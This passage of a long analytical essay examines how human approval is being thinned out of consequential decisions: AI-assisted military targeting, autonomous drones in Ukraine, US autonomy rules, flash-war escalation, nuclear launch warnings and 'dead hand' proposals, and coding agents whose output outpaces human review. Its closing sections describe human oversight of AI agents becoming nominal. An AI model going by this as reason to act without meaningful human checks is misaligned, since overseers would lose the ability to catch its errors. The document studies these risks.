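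Some American officers say that rivals are already trying to remove people from decisions to fire. Ross Coffman, a retired general, told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are developing weapons that fire automatically when they detect movement. If he is right, that is a stronger reason to build faster defences against those weapons than to spend less time checking a list of fixed buildings, because the weapons do not make a naval base harder to find.

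The doctrine also acknowledges that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it cautions against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. Wondrasek notes that the doctrine offers no ethical guidelines for resolving those dilemmas. The warning about oversight is general and does not specify how long a check should take or what evidence it requires.

### Whether a human decision is enough

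Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Hegseth's statement could be true without answering their concern, because a person who approves a target may know only what the software has shown them.

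Congress has had trouble establishing the basic facts. Early in the war, Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that lawmakers did not know enough to say whether a person always approved strikes, and that he was not looking for that level of detail (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*).

Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, thinks the debate about who decides misses the larger risk. In his experience, unchallenged false assumptions often led to civilian deaths, and AI can repeat such errors faster. He told O'Connor that checking the results afterwards matters most. These checks are more urgent when there are many strikes. About a week after the Minab strike, evidence was emerging that old intelligence had contributed to it, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. At the first month's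 average pace, the campaign would have hit about 3,000 more targets by then. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes a compulsory pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

Other proposals would improve the check before a strike. Eli Talbert, as summarised by Wondrasek, proposes hiding the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, so that the score cannot sway it. The analyst would also have to write a one-sentence reason, and a different person would authorise the attack. An officer reviewing 1,440 names in a shift, at 20 seconds each, would not have time for this, so the army would have to hire more reviewers or approve fewer targets.

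In July 2026 three members of the House, from both parties, introduced a bill on human authority over autonomous weapons. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons. Because of the word "or", a person who merely monitors the system might satisfy this requirement. Commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. This stricter rule would not necessarily have saved the school in Minab. A commander could have checked the target against the outdated military database, which did not use AI and contained the same mistake, though a recent satellite photograph would have shown the playground.

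## Drones in Ukraine and the rules for autonomous weapons

In Ukraine, the pilot of a small attack drone sees through its camera and steers it by radio until it hits. Drones of all kinds carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute that wants the American military to hand much more of this work to software. Russia may already have a drone that chooses its own targets. The White House has ordered new rules for such weapons, partly because of what America's rivals are doing.

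### Jamming, labour and speed

Most drones crash or drift off course when they lose the radio link to their pilot. An enemy can jam the link by transmitting on the same frequencies, and hills or the curve of the earth can block it. The risk of losing the link grows near the end of the flight, when the drone drops low and approaches the jammers that protect its target.

Labour is the second problem. CSIS puts the crew for a strike with one small drone at three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. If an army flew 200,000 such missions a month and each occupied four people for an hour, it would need about 3,300 people working eight-hour shifts every day. If the commander's decision took one minute, all the decisions would fill the shifts of only 14 people. Nearly all the labour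 savings would come from automating the flying and preparation.

Approval also takes little time. A drone that flies 10 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to arrive, so dropping a ten-second approval would shorten the mission by less than 3%. The commander can often decide while the drone is on its way. The delay would matter more if one person directed hundreds of drones at once, because approval requests would pile up. CSIS expects future drone forces to produce more data and faster decisions than human operators can handle.

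For now, jamming is probably a stronger reason to remove human approval than speed or labour, because a person can approve an attack only if the video arrives and the answer gets back. But armies can sometimes keep the operator involved despite jamming. Both sides also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, though the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag. The operator can also choose the target before the link fails.

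### From target recognition to the final dive

Software has taken over the pilot's work in stages.

| Stage | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Target recognition | Marks possible targets in the video | Chooses a target and flies the drone |
| Navigation assistance | Helps the drone stay on course | Chooses a target and directs the attack |
| Guidance in the last stretch | Follows the chosen target and steers into it, even without a link | Chooses the target before the final dive |
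| Full autonomy | Finds, selects and attacks a target | Launches the drone |

Target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine. Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, used both, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could then adjust their course after losing the signal, and use their cameras to identify and prioritise targets.

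Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS paper, roughly estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At 15%, an army needs 6.7 drones on average for each hit, and at 75% it needs 1.3. If each mission takes four people an hour, the labour for one hit falls from about 27 hours to just over five. The army gets this saving while a person still chooses every target. These are battlefield estimates and not the results of a controlled test, so they are better evidence of a large improvement than of its exact size.

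A target chosen in advance may change before the drone arrives. Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the drones may attack them individually. If they did, software would decide which tanks had belonged to the formation that a person approved for attack.

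### What is known about the V2U

Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence calls it an autonomous loitering munition, a flying bomb that can search an area for a target before it dives. It can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator, even where jamming makes radio control impossible. Ukraine's military intelligence service examined recovered V2Us and reported that they carry a commercial Nvidia processor and navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain.

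This evidence comes mainly from Ukraine, Russia's opponent. A wreck can show that a drone was able to recognise targets, but it is harder to tell whether a person had already picked the target. There is no reliable public figure for how often the V2U hits its intended target.

Accounts also differ on whether anyone has fielded full autonomy. CSIS states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later in the same paper says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The inconsistency may come partly from differing definitions. In the first passage, full autonomy means that a drone receives a goal and works out everything else, including its route and how to strike. The Pentagon's definition requires only that a weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.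 The V2U might meet the Pentagon's definition but not the stricter one.

Autonomous weapons are arguably decades old by the Pentagon's definition. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible autonomous use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating forces in Libya, which the manufacturer disputes.

An army may also keep an operator whom the technology no longer needs. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can carry out a whole mission while a person supervises. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Just Security treats this as a choice about how to use the weapon.

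### Which conditions hold for drones

The first condition holds only partly, because an army gains more from resisting jamming and saving labour than from deciding a few seconds sooner. The second condition mostly fails today because human approval is rarely the slowest step in an attack, though it could hold for large swarms.

Whether hesitating is worse than hitting the wrong target depends on where the drone flies. Over ground that only the enemy occupies, hesitating may let a vehicle escape, while a drone that picks the wrong target will usually still hit something that belongs to the enemy. Near a town or the army's own soldiers, hitting the wrong target can do much more harm than letting the right one escape.

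The fourth condition holds because no treaty requires human approval of each attack. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a United Nations weapons convention for more than a decade. In 2023 the UN called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but governments still disagree even on how to define them.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate".

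The directive separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which may attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a certain model do not. A drone that guides itself over the last stretch of its flight is therefore semi-autonomous if a person has chosen its target.

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before use in the field. They check that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, will break off or ask an operator. They also check the testing plans, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and whether trained operators can understand the controls.

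Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if humans supervise them and they target objects, not people. This exemption fits defences such as Phalanx. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

Together, these rules require people to approve a weapon system, but not each shot it fires. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 update, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). In June 2026, a Pentagon official gave a stricter account, telling NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That may describe how the military has behaved, but the directive does not require it.

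### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the rules every year after that. Trump wrote that competitors had deployed autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", and that earlier administrations had slowed America down with bureaucracy. The memorandum's goal is a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary.

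The memorandum also holds commanders responsible for AI and requires systems to be controllable. But it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a human on the loop would meet the requirement.

Even before the memorandum, some senior defence leaders had said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. CSIS adds that Russia learns from each use of an autonomous weapon, and that the United States cannot match this by deliberating. This supports starting early, and would apply even if the weapons reacted no faster than people. The CSIS paper proposes experiments during military training, which would let American forces learn without removing human approval in combat.

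The revised directive was due on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have finished the revision without releasing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a hurried update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgement. His office requested a reply by 26 June that would also explain how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that the discussion must take account of adversaries' new capabilities because American forces will have to respond to them.

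The Pentagon had already clashed with Anthropic over autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) calls unprecedented coercive actions against an American technology company. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to make sure that no supplier can disable an AI system the military depends on.

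### The Senate's proposal

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the annual defence bill, which would turn the directive's reviews into law. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses.

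These rules would give the phrase "human judgment" more substance, but they would not require a person to approve each attack. The committee also urged the military to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the office that would check whether autonomous weapons work under realistic conditions.

The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put strong safeguards in the bill. Even the Senate's version would bind only American forces, so it could not relieve the pressure from rivals.

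### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he said the lesson from Ukraine was that a military needs a system built to adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars. The army, navy and other services will each set up their own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

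According to a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach its first working stage by 1 October. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, notes that creating such a command requires legislation. The memo's signatories wrote that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

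Despite its name, the command describes its mission mostly as building cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange", which means spending less on weapons than the enemy spends to stop them. It does not mention removing human approval. But a force that buys far more drones than its crews can fly will have a strong reason to automate, and the labour problem in Ukraine suggests it would automate flying first.

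### Escalation at machine speed

Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer warned in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that opposing autonomous forces could start or widen a war by accident. Suppose two fleets of armed drones patrol close to each other in a crisis. Each side fears losing its drones to a surprise attack, so it sets them to return fire at once. One drone malfunctions or mistakes a harmless turn for an attack, and fires. The other side's drones fire back, and the first side's drones treat that response as a new attack. Neither army can test in advance how the two fleets will interact, because it does not have the other's software.

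In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former American soldier and Pentagon official, calls this a "flash war", a term based on the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. Nobody can halt both sides of a war the way an exchange can halt trading.

The comparison with trading is less exact because weapons have to cross a physical distance. If the drones are 500 metres apart and fly at 30 metres a second, each attack takes about 17 seconds. If a commander needs 30 seconds to understand what is happening and order a stop, only one or two rounds of attacks would take place first. Many more could take place in that time with missiles at close range or attacks on computer networks. Even one round might start a war if it kills people, though a government may find it easier to overlook the loss of a few uncrewed drones.

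Horowitz, writing as an academic in *When Speed Kills* (2019), added that fear of an enemy's speed could be dangerous before any machine makes a mistake, because a government that expects to lose quickly once fighting begins has a reason to attack first or to give its weapons more autonomy.

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government, explored these dangers in a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). The players represented countries including the United States, Japan and China in a fictional future conflict where autonomous weapons were widespread. They could choose how much freedom to give their weapons.

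The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed the level of autonomy to show resolve, presumably because an opponent may find a threat more credible if no person has to confirm it. That is a reason to remove people even when reaction time does not matter. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially signs that it wants to de-escalate.

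This was a single exploratory game with no real autonomous weapons in it. It shows one way accidental escalation could happen, but not how likely it is. People who know a game is about AI and escalation may also be more inclined to look for both.

### Whether commanders would give up control

A common reply is that commanders distrust weapons they cannot control, since a weapon that attacks the wrong target can kill their own troops or start a fight they did not want. Horowitz made this point in 2019. In 2026 he told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the new directive because he trusted the military to put reliability first, but he still thought Congress should write into law the central role of people in decisions to use force.

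There is some evidence that militaries sometimes keep tighter human control than a weapon requires. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the air force barred crews from firing without its permission. Anduril's customers could let the Altius drone attack with an operator only supervising, but they reportedly had the operator make the final decision.

Distrust of autonomous weapons is a weaker safeguard when an army is losing, because a commander whose drones cannot get through the jamming may accept an unreliable autonomous one. Distrust also fades as the weapons improve. A drone that has picked the right target in 10,000 exercises will seem safe, and for most missions it will be. But those exercises would not show how it behaves when it first meets an enemy's autonomous weapons. As with the trading programs in the Flash Crash, each weapon could work as usual while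 the two sides' weapons together did something no commander expected.

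## Nuclear launch decisions, where people have been kept

As far as outsiders know, every nuclear-armed country still leaves the decision to retaliate to people. Based on the argument from competition, one would expect machines to make that decision by now, because a nuclear missile fired from a submarine can reach the United States in about 15 minutes and the countries that have such missiles are rivals.

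### A president's few minutes

In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach America. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) puts the flight time of a land-based missile at about 30 minutes and of a submarine-launched missile at about 15.

Satellites first detect the heat of the rocket engines. Officers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, then judge whether the signal is real. Staff connect the president with military advisers, who describe the attack and the possible responses. If the president orders a launch, crews must receive the order, check its codes and fire. The times in the table are plausible assumptions for a case in which the president wants American missiles to leave before the incoming ones land.

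| Step | Land-based missile | Submarine's missile |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Minute 1 | Minute 1 |
| Officers judge that it is an attack | Minute 4 | Minute 4 |
| Advisers have briefed the president | Minute 8 | Minute 8 |
| Last moment for the president's order | Minute 25 | Minute 10 |
| The missile lands | Minute 30 | Minute 15 |

The president has 17 minutes to decide in the first case and two in the second. The 17 minutes shrink if the president waits for a second source, ground radar, to confirm the attack, because it cannot detect a distant missile until the missile rises above the horizon. If confirmation comes at minute 15, ten minutes remain.

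Launching on warning means firing before the enemy's missiles land. It appeals mainly to countries that keep missiles in underground silos, because an enemy knows where the silos are and may destroy them. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, so a leader who acts on a false warning starts a nuclear war.

A machine that ordered retaliation as soon as satellites detected a launch would act at minute 1, seven minutes before anyone briefed the president. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer as saying that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch. If sending and carrying out the order takes five minutes, only a machine could launch on warning of such a missile. People account for most of the delay, so the second condition holds.

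### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Interceptor aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations and found no missiles. Software simulating an attack for a test had sent its data to the live warning displays. The alarm lasted about six minutes.

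On 3 June 1980 the displays showed two missiles from submarines, then many more. The numbers kept changing, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks. Bomber crews started their engines while officers again found nothing in the original satellite and radar data. The cause was a faulty computer chip, reportedly worth 46 cents. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. The fault recurred three days later.

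One of these alarms almost reached President Jimmy Carter, though accounts differ on which. In his memoirs, Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, recalls that a military aide phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 220 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and the aide called back to say there were 2,200. About a minute before Brzezinski planned to wake Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing.

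The best-known false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre for the new early-warning satellites when the system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov judged it false. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

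### What Petrov decided and what others would have checked

Keating writes that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors, but Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He could not launch anything himself. He had to decide whether to tell his superiors that the attack was real.

Petrov doubted the warning for several reasons. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He knew the system was new, and the ground radars had not detected any missiles, although it was too early for them to. By his own account, he thought the chances that the attack was real were about even. Another officer on that shift might have reported an attack. Petrov said his colleagues were all professional soldiers trained to follow orders, and that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education.

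It is much less certain that such a report would have led to war. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither country would consider using nuclear weapons based on data from a single system, and that radars, satellites and intelligence would all have to confirm an attack. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, but Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, also doubts that a satellite alarm alone would have triggered a launch. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, thought that leaders with only minutes to decide might well have retaliated. Petrov probably removed a serious danger, but there were other checks after him.

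The response to the American alarms depended less on one person's judgement, because officers followed an established procedure for checking the displays against the satellites and radars. They also had a lot of practice. A 1980 report to the US Senate by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to assess a possible threat. At that rate, a machine that could launch by itself and misjudged only one such alarm in 1,000 would start a war about once every ten years.

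### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike might kill them before they could order retaliation, so they built Perimeter, which went into service in the mid-1980s and is often called the "dead hand". David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, the best-known account of the system, draws partly on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it.

In a crisis, the leadership would switch Perimeter on. The system then monitored whether the military command could still communicate, and used sensors to look for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected explosions and the command could no longer communicate, the authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

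Soviet designers considered a version without the officers but rejected it, according to Hoffman. The machine therefore detected an attack and delivered the order, while a crew kept the final step. It is unclear how free the crew was to refuse. The officers might have followed a checklist, knowing only that the country outside was in ruins and their superiors did not answer. Lowther and McGiffin report that Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, has said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it. Outsiders do not know whether the improved system still has a crew.

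Perimeter could make accidental war less likely, because a Soviet leader who received an ambiguous warning no longer had to fire before any missiles landed. He could switch the system on and wait, knowing that someone would retaliate even if he died. If the warning was false, no explosions would follow and the crew would never receive authority to launch. Yarynich considered this the system's main benefit.

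The benefit depends on sensors that do not mistake an accident or an earthquake for an attack. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could calm Soviet leaders but not deter an American strike on them.

### Why a force that survives can wait

Submarines give leaders the same freedom to wait without an automatic system. Suppose eight American submarines are at sea, each carrying 20 missiles with four warheads apiece. An enemy that destroyed every silo and bomber base would still face 640 warheads, and the president could order their use an hour or a day later.

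The effect on a leader's choice is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability that a warning is real, G the gain from launching at once if it is, and C the loss from launching if it is false. Launching on warning makes sense only if

p × G > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + G)

Because submarines at sea could still retaliate, launching at once saves only the missiles in silos. If that gain is a hundredth of the loss from starting a war by mistake, a leader needs to be more than 99% sure the warning is true before launching. If the gain and the loss were equally large, the threshold would be 50%, which matches Petrov's even odds.

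A president who launches by mistake also suffers the loss, since he or she can expect Russian or Chinese missiles in return, whereas a bank may pass the cost of a missed error on to its customers. The third condition therefore fails for a country with secure submarines, and the first is weak because such a country gains little by launching sooner.

Some countries have only a few missiles at known sites and could lose them all in a first strike, so they have much more to gain from speed. Submarines would also offer less protection if an enemy learned to track them. And the United States creates some of the time pressure on its presidents by still keeping its silo missiles ready to launch on warning.

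### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin argue that new Russian weapons are shrinking the time a president has to decide, possibly to six minutes at most. They discuss four options for the United States. It could build a force that survives a first strike, attack first when intelligence shows that an enemy is about to, or place missiles close to its rivals so that they face the same time pressure and agree to arms control. The fourth option is an AI system that detects an attack, chooses among responses the president has approved in advance, and orders the launch.

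Field (2019) noted the proposal's similarity to the Soviet Perimeter system in *Strangelove redux*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The proposal would go further than Perimeter, as Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge. Their system would act on its own assessment of incoming missiles, whereas Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions and then left the launch to a crew. In 1979 or 1980, the proposed system might have launched because of a simulation or a broken chip, unless its designers had made it check the original data as the officers did.

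Lowther and McGiffin object to relying on forces that survive a first strike because it means accepting the deaths of many Americans in that strike, and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders. But launching sooner would not stop the missiles already in flight. It could save lives only by destroying weapons the enemy had held back, or by deterring the attack in the first place, which secure submarines can also do.

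O'Brien's reply, *Whither Skynet?* (2019), disputes that warning times have changed much. Russia's Avangard, a weapon that glides to its target through the atmosphere, is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile but slower over a long flight, so it gives leaders more time. Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo, threatens ports but not the headquarters of Strategic Command, which directs America's nuclear forces from inland Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from near the coast could give very little warning, but O'Brien points out that Soviet submarines posed that threat decades ago.

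This last point shows that the danger is old but doesn't show that it is small. O'Brien would address it by protecting the leaders and their communications, for example by restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft or adding mobile command posts. He also suggests a letter of last resort, like the one each British missile submarine carries, which contains the prime minister's instructions in case an attack destroys the government. Like Perimeter, the letter makes retaliation possible after the leaders are dead, but a submarine's crew can spend days confirming that the attack happened.

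O'Brien doubts that AI could judge an attack better than people, because a rival has every reason to feed false data to American sensors before a war and may destroy the sensors and cut communications once fighting starts. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned AI's success at the board game Go, but O'Brien replies that a Go program always has accurate data on where the pieces are. Lowther and McGiffin concede that a Go program learns by playing repeatedly, and that nobody can fight repeated nuclear wars to train a machine. They also write that AI is "no panacea" and that their main concern is not which solution America picks.

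### What governments have put in writing

American policy rules out their fourth option. A 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli quotes, bars agencies from using AI to remove a human from "actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out such decisions. This statement of policy is weaker than a ban. A 2023 bill to forbid spending on autonomous nuclear launches did not pass.

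Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping extended the principle to China when they met in Peru in November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they agreed that people must stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed this. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from the Washington research institute CNAS, says the agreement took a year of "grinding diplomacy".

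Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither side had feared that the other was about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Both countries therefore gave up little by making the promise. It also includes no inspections, and an inspector would struggle to prove that a rival's software still requires a human decision. No enforceable rule binds all nuclear powers, so the fourth condition holds, and human control must have survived for other reasons.

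In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that their militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Such contacts could help a leader check a suspicious alarm, though a rival planning a real attack would also deny that one was coming.

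President Donald Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same interview he described the limit as applying to "major military actions". That narrower limit would exclude most military uses of AI.

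China's written account contains neither version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", without mentioning weapons. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. Separately, Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents reached agreements on nuclear risks.

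### AI between the sensors and the president

All these promises concern who makes the decision. A president could make the decision and still depend on AI for everything he or she knows about the attack. Keating argues that this can go wrong, and cites the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo that an American analyst had prepared with AI. The military had time to discover that error, but a president with two minutes would probably have to accept the report, and the approval would be nominal.

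AI could also weaken the safeguard that worked in 1979 and 1980. Suppose satellites and radars each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, independently of each other. Both will be wrong at the same time only once in a million checks. Now suppose a program combines their data into a single picture and falsely reports an attack once in 10,000 checks. A president who sees only the combined picture will receive false warnings about a hundred times as often as one who waits for both sources to show an attack.

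The program might still be worth having if officers can look at the original data. O'Brien, who opposes letting AI decide, wants it to help analysts connect information. In 1962 American intelligence photographed the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* at a base that stored nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis ended. Connecting them sooner would have warned President John F. Kennedy, whose commanders were planning to bomb and invade the island, that nuclear warheads might already be there.

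During an attack, AI could also give a president more time. If it cut the officers' assessment from three minutes to a few seconds, the president would have almost five minutes in the submarine case instead of two. But the officers would have only seconds to call the radar stations and find out whether the missiles on their screens were real.

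## Coding agents and research inside AI companies

Software companies have handed much of their work to AI in less than four years, even though, unlike a president or a ship's captain, they rarely have to make decisions within minutes. Programmers first handed over the job of keeping a task going until it is done.

### From re-prompting to week-long tasks

A programmer using an early chatbot asked for code, copied it into an editor, ran it, pasted the error message back and asked again. The work stopped whenever the programmer did. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its own model Claude, dates this stage to 2023–2025.

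In spring 2023 hobbyists tried to automate the user's part. Auto-GPT, written by Toran Bruce Richards, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a goal, had it propose an action, carried out the action and used the result in the next prompt. By default it asked the user to approve each action, but users could approve several in advance or turn approval off. It often repeated steps without making progress.

Much of the trouble comes from small errors that add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a 50-step task only 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time.

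Later agents make fewer mistakes, and they can run their own code, see it fail and try something else. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting after another, found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that customers also now hand Claude whole tasks more often than they work through them with it step by step.

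METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this progress with tasks that people have also done. It rates each task by how long it takes a person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Year | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2025 | About 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours |
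| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About one working week |

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

At a success rate of 50%, people still have a lot to check. A manager who assigns ten week-long tasks can expect about five to fail, and someone has to identify the failures.

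People also still choose most of the goals. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

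Agents do far better once someone has set the goal and a way to score it. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a group of agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

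### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

On most software teams, a colleague reviews and approves each change before it is merged into the shared code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company says human review has become a bottleneck.

Suppose each engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day and review 100 lines by a colleague, at 200 lines an hour. The review took half an hour. With eight times as much code it takes four hours, and with 45 times as much it would take 22.5 hours. An engineer who spent only four hours reviewing the 45-fold amount would have about three seconds per line, so the approval would be nominal.

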